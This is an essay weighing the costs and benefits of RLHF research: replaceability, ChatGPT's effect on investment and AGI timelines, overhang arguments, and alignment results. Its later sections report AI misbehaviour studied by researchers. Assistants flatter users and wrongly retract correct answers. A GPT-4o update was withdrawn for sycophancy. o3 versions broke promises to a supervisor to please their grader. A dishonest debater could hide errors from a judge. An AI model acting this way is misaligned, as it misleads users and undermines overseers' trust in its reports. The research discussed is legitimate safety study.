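Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT and kept it private. The company later said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It made Claude available to businesses in March 2023, by which time, as it explained, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Ngo, who is harsh about most of Anthropic's strategy, counts this as one of its laudable moves in *What just happened?*

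Anthropic gave up a chance to be first by holding back its chatbot out of caution, but this may have done little to delay others. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because of rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's chatbot helped prompt the launch even though Anthropic hadn't released it.

This is close to Ngo's main objection to the argument from replaceability. He does not remember clearly how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. He writes that the most likely candidate was another group of researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and were excusing their own work in the same way. He calls this, at the very least, "a colossal coordination failure."

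The excuse that others would have built it anyway can be true for each group but misleading for all of them together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that OpenAI is ready to launch a chatbot today, Anthropic would launch one in three months, DeepMind in six, and a company with no interest in safety in 18. If only OpenAI holds back, the first launch is delayed by three months. If only Anthropic or only DeepMind holds back, there is no delay, because OpenAI still launches today. If all three hold back, the delay is 18 months, though their separate effects add up to only three. Each group can therefore honestly say that its own restraint would achieve little, even when their combined restraint would achieve much more.

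Ngo's case is weaker than he makes it sound, because other companies were building chatbots too. In the comments he writes that safety people were deeply involved in "all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022." That is fair if "ChatGPT-like" means general assistants trained with RLHF, but it leaves out LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI, whose developers would have gone on improving them. Google in particular had the chips, the researchers and, in FLAN and LaMDA, most of the separate pieces of an assistant. Joint restraint by the developers of the three systems might have delayed chatbots like ChatGPT by a year or two, but it would not have prevented them.

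Chain-of-thought prompting is a small example of an idea that some people kept quiet about. It means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it much better at problems with several steps. According to Ngo, an independent researcher known as Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream but did not publicize it widely, as far as Ngo knows because of concern about speeding up capabilities. Another commenter on *What just happened?* had pressed EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, to keep quiet about it too. In January 2022 a Google team led by Jason Wei, the first author of the FLAN paper, published the technique. The commenter is no longer sure that the silence made any difference or would be worth repeating.

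That outcome is discouraging, but chain-of-thought prompting is about the easiest kind of idea to rediscover. Anyone with access to a good language model could discover it by chance in an afternoon. RLHF took labelers, several models and a lot of engineering, so withholding it should have delayed others for longer.

### If the costs were replaceable, were the benefits?

Habryka found it odd that people defending RLHF research in earlier arguments with him had said their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them. They had not rested their case on the claim that others would do it anyway. It is natural to believe that one's own research makes a difference, but that belief is hard to reconcile with the later defense that the harm would have happened regardless.

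Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it made no difference, good or bad. If not, the commenter argued, the researchers are responsible for its effect on capabilities, and their work did net harm.

Christiano rejected both parts of the commenter's argument. He replied that an effect on capabilities is a downside to weigh against the benefits, and that having a downside does not make the work harmful overall. He also said that work others would have done later still matters, because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He thought this was the main way anything has an effect in science and engineering. He pointed out that, by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would make no difference to the arrival of AGI, since somebody would eventually have done that too.

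He is right about the logic, but his reply works only if RLHF brought the benefits forward by more than the harms. That is possible in principle. Suppose safety researchers had a usable method in 2020, RLHF became commercially valuable in 2022, and others would have had it working in 2023. Researchers then gained three years to study and build on the method, while companies gained one year of better products. If others had been ready by 2022, researchers would have gained two years and companies nothing. In either case, researchers gain two more years than companies, because the method had no commercial use for its first two years.

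Christiano seems to have had such a lead in mind when he said that doing RLHF early let researchers start sooner on the next thing. But he also said that the next thing mostly didn't work yet. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100. He conceded that researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. The early years of RLHF work, which had no commercial effect, were therefore worth less to safety than he had hoped.

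He also replied that safety researchers could do the work differently. He thought it was good to push people toward a clean, flexible method and away from a hackier one that gave developers no way to adjust the reward. A company interested only in growth might, for instance, have trained its chatbot directly on how long people kept talking to it. If safety researchers prevented that, they achieved something their replacements would not have, even if those replacements would have started only a month later.

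But Habryka thinks the method's flexibility also made it commercially important. Inventing a clean method did not stop anyone from using it badly, since a reward model can learn to predict what keeps people talking as easily as what they would approve of on reflection.

The reply therefore defeats the dilemma logically, but it doesn't show that RLHF was worth it. Anyone who defends the research by appealing to replaceability has to apply the same delay to both sides and then explain what safety researchers did with the extra time.

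### Reasoning models as a check

The training of reasoning models, the next big advance, offers a rough test of these guesses because it also used reinforcement learning on language models but did not need human feedback. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check, and reward them for correct answers. If this method grew out of RLHF, the safety researchers' influence on capabilities went well beyond ChatGPT, but if it arrived independently, developers would have applied reinforcement learning to language models anyway.

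OpenAI was the first large company to develop a reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. He describes spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to absorb that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within their lifetimes. The company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

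Pachocki calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants" but does not connect it with RLSlow. More generally, he regards new algorithms as discoveries that researchers make along the way as they get more computing power. This view implies that almost any method, including RLHF, is replaceable. His company has bet heavily on computing power, so one would expect him to hold this view.

The researchers behind o1 had mixed backgrounds. Pachocki had worked on a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and Noam Brown was known for programs that beat professionals at poker. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, introduces o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and adds that many leading labs had long wanted to do this.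 An investor's publicity is weak evidence, but the account fits the researchers' earlier work.

Lightman, however, came to o1 from work closely related to RLHF. He was the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), for which OpenAI trained a reward model on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Leike and Schulman were co-authors, and the paper argued that the method had advantages for alignment. OpenAI's work on reasoning therefore drew on at least some of the people and techniques involved in RLHF, even if the decisive results came from elsewhere.

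Other groups had started on the idea before ChatGPT and without help from alignment researchers. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model attempt problems, kept the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and trained it further on those. A few months later a team at Salesforce used reinforcement learning to improve a code-writing model, basing the reward on whether the code passed its tests. Jan Kulveit, who runs an alignment research group in Prague, writes in a comment on *What just happened?* that in early 2023 his group discussed how much having no space to think limited language models. They considered fixing this an easy way to improve capabilities and deliberately wrote nothing about it.

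The clearest technical evidence comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company published R1 along with an experimental version, R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero's training used no demonstrations, human ratings or reward model. A program checked the answers, and the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. On the same day, Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way.

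Both companies already knew from o1 that the approach worked, so their work was not independent of OpenAI's. But it shows that a lab could build a reasoning model without having done RLHF first. DeepSeek's algorithm was a simplified version of PPO, which Schulman and his colleagues had designed for robots and games. It also included a drift penalty much like the one OpenAI's safety researchers had used in 2019, but the penalty was not essential, since other developers soon got good results without it.

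RLHF probably made reasoning models come somewhat sooner, by giving OpenAI the people and software to run reinforcement learning on large language models. But reasoning models would very likely have come without it. A company that already rewards a language model for correct answers needs only a small step to reward it for answers that people like. DeepSeek took that step. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for the finished R1 the company added supervised examples and, at the end, a round of reinforcement learning with reward models trained on preferences.

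## What the launch did to investment, rivalry and timelines

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within three months Microsoft had committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI, and Google had announced a rival chatbot. Both companies were already spending heavily on language models, so some of what followed the launch would have happened without it.

### Users, rivals and money

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The figure is approximate because UBS relied on an outside firm's measurements of web traffic. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that about 13 million people a day visited the site that month, more than twice as many as in December. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half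 years.

Google's management reacted within weeks. On December 22, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Chief executive Sundar Pichai changed plans in order to speed up AI development. According to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, he brought in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings. Quartz, drawing on interviews by Wired, says Google reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023).

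It is less clear how much sooner Google acted because of ChatGPT. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* notes that other reports had pointed to a release in May, but that nobody outside the company knows whether Google brought the date forward. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said Google had hesitated because it didn't think its chatbot was ready to be a product. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line." Pichai had an interest in making Google look only slightly behind. Still, Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, by April 2022, so ChatGPT's launch probably changed Google's willingness to release models more than its ability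 to build them.

The Microsoft deal is an even weaker example of ChatGPT's effect. In January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a multiyear investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion, and promised to spend more on specialized supercomputers. It had already invested in 2019 and 2021. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on October 21, almost six weeks before the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that the two companies had been discussing the deal for months and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing it. ChatGPT didn't start the negotiations, though it may have improved OpenAI's terms.

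OpenAI's valuation is also hard to interpret. In January 2023 investors were discussing a share sale that would value the company at about $29 billion. SiliconANGLE had reported a valuation of nearly $20 billion for a 2021 share sale, so the increase would be about $9 billion. Another Fortune (2023) report described the new price as more than double the old one, which implies an increase of at least $14.5 billion. Either way, the rise covers more than a year in which OpenAI also released the image generator DALL-E 2 and trained GPT-4. A higher valuation is also different from investment, because the company receives only what investors pay for new shares.

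According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose from roughly $3 billion in 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023, the first full year after the launch. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly, to about $96 billion, so investment in other kinds of AI must have fallen by more than $20 billion. Investors were cutting back on technology companies generally, and the total might have fallen further without ChatGPT. But some of the money probably moved from other AI companies to generative AI companies. The total rose by about 45% in 2024. These figures exclude what large companies spend on their own research and data centers, which became the most expensive part of the race.

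Investors' enthusiasm for generative AI began before ChatGPT. In October 2022 Stability AI, which made an image generator, raised $101 million, and Jasper, which sold writing software built on GPT-3, raised $125 million. Investors valued each at $1 billion or more. Fortune (2023) credited ChatGPT only with having "helped create a fervor among investors."

New competitors arrived in 2023. Elon Musk founded xAI, former researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In China, Moonshot and DeepSeek started that year. ChatGPT's success very likely encouraged most of these decisions, but the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought thousands of AI chips before the launch. Several well-funded language model companies, including Adept and Inflection, were founded in early 2022 or earlier.

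The boom has since become much larger than anything people were discussing in early 2023. In *What just happened?*, from August 2026, Ngo cites figures that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the world's oil and gas producers. The rivalry has also continued. Goldman reports that in December 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, Altman declared a "code red" of his own over Google's latest model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports that Google's chatbot had 900 million regular users in May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

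Ngo calls the launch one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI. He may be right, but the launch was not responsible for all the investment that followed. Better models, new uses such as programming, and the companies' own revenue also attracted money, and all of them would have existed in some form without the November 2022 launch.

### Christiano and Habryka on the $10 billion

Habryka and Christiano made the most detailed attempt to quantify the launch's effect on investment, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano thought this was totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone investment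 in the company, and thought that Codex (OpenAI's programming model), GPT-4 and DALL-E were all major parts of the valuation. He also wanted a large correction for replaceability, and suggested asking how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

Habryka based his $10 billion figure on a guess that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or between $50 billion and $125 billion, depended on things like which products took off. His $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for by far the biggest AI product of recent years. He added that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had probably made an even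 bigger difference to investment.

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what counted as investment in AI. Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining it so broadly. On a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that figure.

Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with an average salary of $300,000 and two dollars of capital for every dollar of pay, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. Their entire staffs numbered only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, which an extra $10 billion would increase by nearly 7%.

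Christiano had also complained that if every important cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out a flaw in this argument. When causes are independent, it is their variances that add up, and variance is the square of the typical size of an effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 independent causes can each have an effect of $10 billion:

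100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

So a $10 billion effect for ChatGPT leaves room for many other effects just as large.

They still disagreed about how the added investment would affect AGI timelines. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

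Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected a good part of the extra money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and guessed that this part would shorten timelines three to five times as much as other money in AI. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to racing, which raised his average. He worried about more companies entering the field partly because Google and Microsoft seemed to him much less careful than the existing AGI labs, whose leaders had been given a lot of independence until then.

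Christiano's well-known remark about "a few days" concerns his own work, not ChatGPT. In a footnote he added long after writing the post, he guessed "wildly" that his part in RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. He guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

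| What would not have happened | Who made the estimate | Effect on timelines |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Neither of them estimated the effect of all RLHF research. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply an effect of at least four to eight weeks. The effect would be smaller if others would soon have done the same work.

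### From dollars to weeks

Neither Christiano nor Habryka showed how he got from money to time. A toy calculation can show what assumptions lead to their answers. Suppose the speed of AI progress grows with the square root of investment, so that four times as much money makes progress twice as fast. If investment is 4% higher for one year, the speed rises by a factor of

√1.04 ≈ 1.02

That is 2% more progress in a year, or about one extra week. If each extra dollar is as effective as three to five ordinary dollars, as Habryka thought, the effective increase in investment is 12% to 20% and the gain is about three to five weeks.

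The square root is only an assumption. If progress were directly proportional to investment, the original 4% would gain about two weeks. If progress grew with the cube root, the gain would be about five days. All of these estimates are far below Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks. But the extra investment may have lasted longer than a year. With the square root and a multiplier of four, each year of extra investment gains about four weeks, so two to four years would match his range.

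This calculation leaves out several things that could make the effect larger. Extra investment may produce better products, which bring in revenue and attract more investment. Better models can also help researchers build the next ones. Racing may lead companies to release models sooner and test them less, which increases the danger even if the date of AGI hardly changes. Other factors could make the effect smaller. Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run some of the extra money will only have raised the price of chips. Some of the money would also have arrived a few months later anyway.

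Christiano's question about moving investment forward in time suggests a different toy model. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Suppose it would have set off the same boom by itself, and that the boom doubled the speed of AI progress. Without ChatGPT, the field would have spent those 15 weeks at the old speed, making as much progress as it could make in seven and a half weeks at the new speed. The launch would therefore have gained seven and a half weeks. If the boom made progress only 20% faster, the same progress would have taken 12 and a half weeks, and the launch would have gained two and a half.

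In this model, the same boom would have started 15 weeks later without the launch, so the launch can't have shortened timelines by more than 15 weeks, however large the boom was. Compounding doesn't change that limit, because all the later growth would also have come 15 weeks later. The launch could therefore have preceded an enormous rise in investment and still shortened timelines by only a few weeks.

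The limit depends on how long something else would have taken to set off the boom. If that had taken a year, a doubling of speed would have gained 26 weeks. Racing could also push the gain past this limit. OpenAI surprised Google in November 2022, and Google may have reacted more strongly to a sudden threat to its search engine than it would have to a better model it was expecting. Pichai's "few months" and OpenAI's plan to release GPT-4 both suggest a short delay, so Christiano's range seems more plausible than Habryka's for the effect through investment alone. Habryka's becomes more plausible if the launch permanently changed how hard the companies competed.

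### Slower now, faster later

The number of weeks matters less if Christiano's overhang argument is right and slower progress early on means faster progress later. He applied the argument to spending as well as to public surprise. He wrote that if companies scaled up their models more slowly now, they would scale up faster later, from a lower level of spending. He thought it would be significantly better for a transformative AI system to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company can increase its spending on a model tenfold much more easily from $1 billion than from $10 billion.

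As a hypothetical example, suppose developers build models worth studying for dangerous behavior in 2028 and models capable of taking over in 2031. If less early investment delays the first until 2029, but companies then catch up and still build the second in 2031, safety researchers gain a year with little to study and lose one of the three years in which they could have learned most. Christiano thought effects like this would "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF, though he did not claim that slowing down was always useless.

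Ngo makes several objections in *What just happened?* He starts from the simplest view of progress, that things take time and doing some earlier lets people do more later. He points out that Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually take over more of the work of improving AI. On that view, pushing AI forward early should have compounding effects.

Ngo also objects that people can use this argument to justify speeding up any one contributor to AI progress, by assuming that something else will eventually limit progress. If researchers justify better algorithms, more investment, greater public understanding and better ways of drawing out models' abilities this way, almost nothing is left to be the limit. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps," because the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to work on.

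The usual answer is that chips are the limit, because their supply is hard to expand. Ngo recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. He later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have added to the computing power that was supposed to be the problem. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

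Ngo's last objection concerns a "software-only singularity," in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress no longer requires more chips. He doesn't expect this himself, but many safety researchers, including Christiano, take it seriously. Ngo argues that they can't also defend earlier work on the grounds that it used up spare hardware, because if they are right about the singularity, that work only brought it closer.

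One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the overhang argument. The commenter said everyone agreed that work on capabilities would make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The argument was that progress beyond a given level of ability would be slower, because fewer chips would exist at the earlier date. This also applies to a software-only singularity, since automated researchers need chips to run on and would work more slowly with fewer of them. The commenter considered the slower progress valuable, though it would have to be weighed against the downside of an earlier start.

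This reply makes the argument logically sound, but it still may not apply to ChatGPT. The argument assumes that starting earlier means having fewer chips at the critical time. If a successful product persuades companies to build many more data centers, the critical time may come sooner and with just as many chips. The commenter admitted that demonstrations of AI's abilities could undermine the argument by drawing more money into hardware, and had not worked out the details. Another commenter thought AI was likely to start improving itself just as investment in hardware was growing fastest, which would make earlier attempts to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible.

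A third commenter had once found the argument extremely convincing but now saw recent events as evidence against it. This commenter thought that if the enthusiasm for language models had begun four years later, the extra four years of improvement in chips would not have made progress much faster. Others still defended the argument, including one who argued that companies would have rushed to expand chip supply whenever the race began, and would have done so faster if it had begun later.

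Sam Marks of Anthropic made the most notable concession, given that he otherwise defended much of the work Ngo was criticizing. Marks wrote that most of Christiano's reasons for his past work looked solid in retrospect, but that the arguments about overhang seemed "bad or half-baked," and he agreed with Ngo's point about the software-only singularity. Christiano's case for RLHF doesn't depend entirely on overhang, so Marks could reject those arguments and still accept the rest.

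The argument is stronger for abilities that people hadn't noticed, such as those of GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT, than for unused chips. But GPT-4 was due within months, so the launch revealed those abilities only a few months sooner.

### An earlier public awakening

Waking the public up may also have had benefits. Christiano wrote in his footnote that bringing forward "a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week" did no major harm and was plausibly good. One of his reasons was that people were doing little to reduce the risks from AI in 2018, when he was working on RLHF, so losing a week then did little harm. The harm is greater once thousands of researchers and officials have started work on the problem.

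Governments began to pay attention after the launch. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May Altman told a US Senate committee that he favored licensing the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test advanced models. Few of these steps would have been likely in 2023 if most politicians had never used a chatbot.

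Some of the work on regulation, like some of the investment, began before the launch. On December 6, 2022, six days after the launch, EU governments agreed on a version of the AI Act that covered general-purpose AI. That was too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced it much. The effects in the United States were less durable than they looked, since no major developer paused in response to the open letter and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

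Habryka worried that regulation would now be harder. A commenter replied that very large companies often favor regulation because they can afford the costs and their smaller competitors can't. The commenter also thought a sudden wave of breakthroughs would frighten ordinary people and make them more willing to support restrictions. Both effects are plausible, and since 2023 AI companies have lobbied for some rules and against others.

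A small improvement in the politics of AI could matter as much as the weeks that Christiano and Habryka were discussing. In December 2022 Christiano guessed that concern about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Suppose that earlier concern made a one-year delay at the critical time 5 percentage points more likely, which is another invented number. The expected gain would be 5% of 52 weeks, or 2.6 weeks, which is within Christiano's range for the time lost to the launch. The delay would also come when safety researchers could learn the most from the models available to them.

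But if GPT-4 would have alerted investors 15 weeks later, it would have alerted politicians too. So anyone who cites GPT-4 to play down ChatGPT's harm also has to discount the benefits of drawing attention to AI earlier.

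## What safety research gained from RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that researchers would struggle with harder alignment methods until they had implemented the basic one, RLHF. He also thought they would learn more about how RLHF fails from a working system than from argument, and that building it would make them better at turning theory into practice. RLHF did give researchers real failures to study and a lot of practical experience. It has done much less to advance the harder methods, which were the main reason for starting the work.

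### How far to trust a reward model

Christiano thought that people worried about AI safety took weak arguments too seriously. He also expected most audiences to ignore speculation about how RLHF could fail if nobody had implemented it or seen it fail.

In October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT came out, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured one such failure. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that summaries got worse after too much training against a reward model. Tracing the decline in detail would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao's team replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled about 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized language models against these reward models, and scored the results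 with the gold model.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. When the team generated many answers to a prompt and kept the one that a small reward model liked best, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the average drift from the original model, measured by the same log ratio as the drift penalty. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the small model's mistakes undo that improvement. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so researchers could estimate how a larger one would behave.

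With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.6, even though the small reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score. The team also found that, with the settings it tried, the drift penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier.

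Alignment researchers had long warned that optimizing an imperfect measure of what people want would eventually produce something they don't want. Gao's team measured this effect and fitted a curve to it that others could test and extend. But their gold model was only a stand-in for human judges, and the curve shows when quality falls, not whether a model has become dangerous. The curve also helped developers of commercial chatbots decide when to stop training.

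### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answer and asked whether it was sure.

The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. The reward model for Claude 2 also favored agreement. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a response that agreed higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction came with a helpful explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher almost half the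 time.

Flattery does not come from RLHF alone. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models repeated users' opinions back to them about as readily as models trained with RLHF. Christiano appreciated many of the investigations in that paper but didn't think they revealed much about the risk from RLHF. Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns flattery from human writing and that RLHF can fail to remove it, or can reward it, because the raters like it too.

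Knowing about sycophancy did not stop it from happening again. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI afterwards believed that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Results from automatic tests and user trials had looked good, although some testers had said the model felt slightly off. Earlier research helped people recognize and explain the failure quickly, but OpenAI had not required the model to pass a sycophancy test before release.

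### Learning to please the grader

A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers and used them to fine-tune two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models responded to them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The team then gave both copies a coding task that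 they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late. Neither had any safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the late version were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

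The late model's 9% is almost as worrying as its 87%. The model can be very honest, but apparently it does this because it expects honesty to score well. The same trend appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, on average across 14 coding tests.

This is only partly a benefit of RLHF. The grader in the documents scored code automatically, and a company that had never collected human ratings could have run the same experiment. RLHF research did make the underlying question familiar several years earlier, when Christiano's team saw an agent exploit a reward model in Pong. The results also come from models before safety training, so they don't show how often the released version of o3 would have broken a promise.

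### Practice with complicated methods

Christiano's claim about engineering experience was partly an answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, including some not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. Christiano thought people could build complicated systems in small steps, and feared that the alternative was an alignment community that avoided engineering altogether.

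By 2024, RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters had gone from a proposal to a working system. That year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code so that people can judge it better. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use, trainers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

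Yudkowsky also objected that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the models it combines. Ngo broadly agrees in *What just happened?*. Better engineering doesn't answer this objection, because building such a system can show that it runs and gives useful answers, but not that it will stay safe once it is more capable than the people checking it.

### Whether the next step came

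Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after RLHF never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. He thinks debate is the only approach with substantial theoretical results. So far he has seen nothing in those results that he considers a significant insight, though he hasn't yet evaluated Irving's mathematical work on debate.

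Researchers found a problem with debate before any language model was good enough to test it with. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that nobody could locate. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to show the judge why. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues published a version of debate designed to avoid this problem, with a proof that it works under certain assumptions. Nobody has shown that real debates between advanced models satisfy those assumptions.

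Experiments with language models have gone better. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the theory of debate predicts.

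The judges in that experiment lacked information rather than ability. To supervise a superhuman model, people would have to judge arguments they could barely follow. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind had weak models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and the results on mathematics and logic were mixed.

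These dates fit Christiano's admission that debate would need a model about 100 times as large as he had thought. Outsiders have estimated that Curie, the model he had in mind, had about 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-3 was about 26 times as large and took about 26 times as much computing to train, which is only about a quarter of a hundredfold increase on either measure. If his revised estimate is right, OpenAI had no model large enough to test the next part of his plan when he left in 2021.

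Some of the later methods also probably did not need RLHF first. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues on Leike's team trained models to criticize summaries by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. This was the first good evidence that models could help people find mistakes, and it did not depend on RLHF, though RLHF was useful in CriticGPT two years later.

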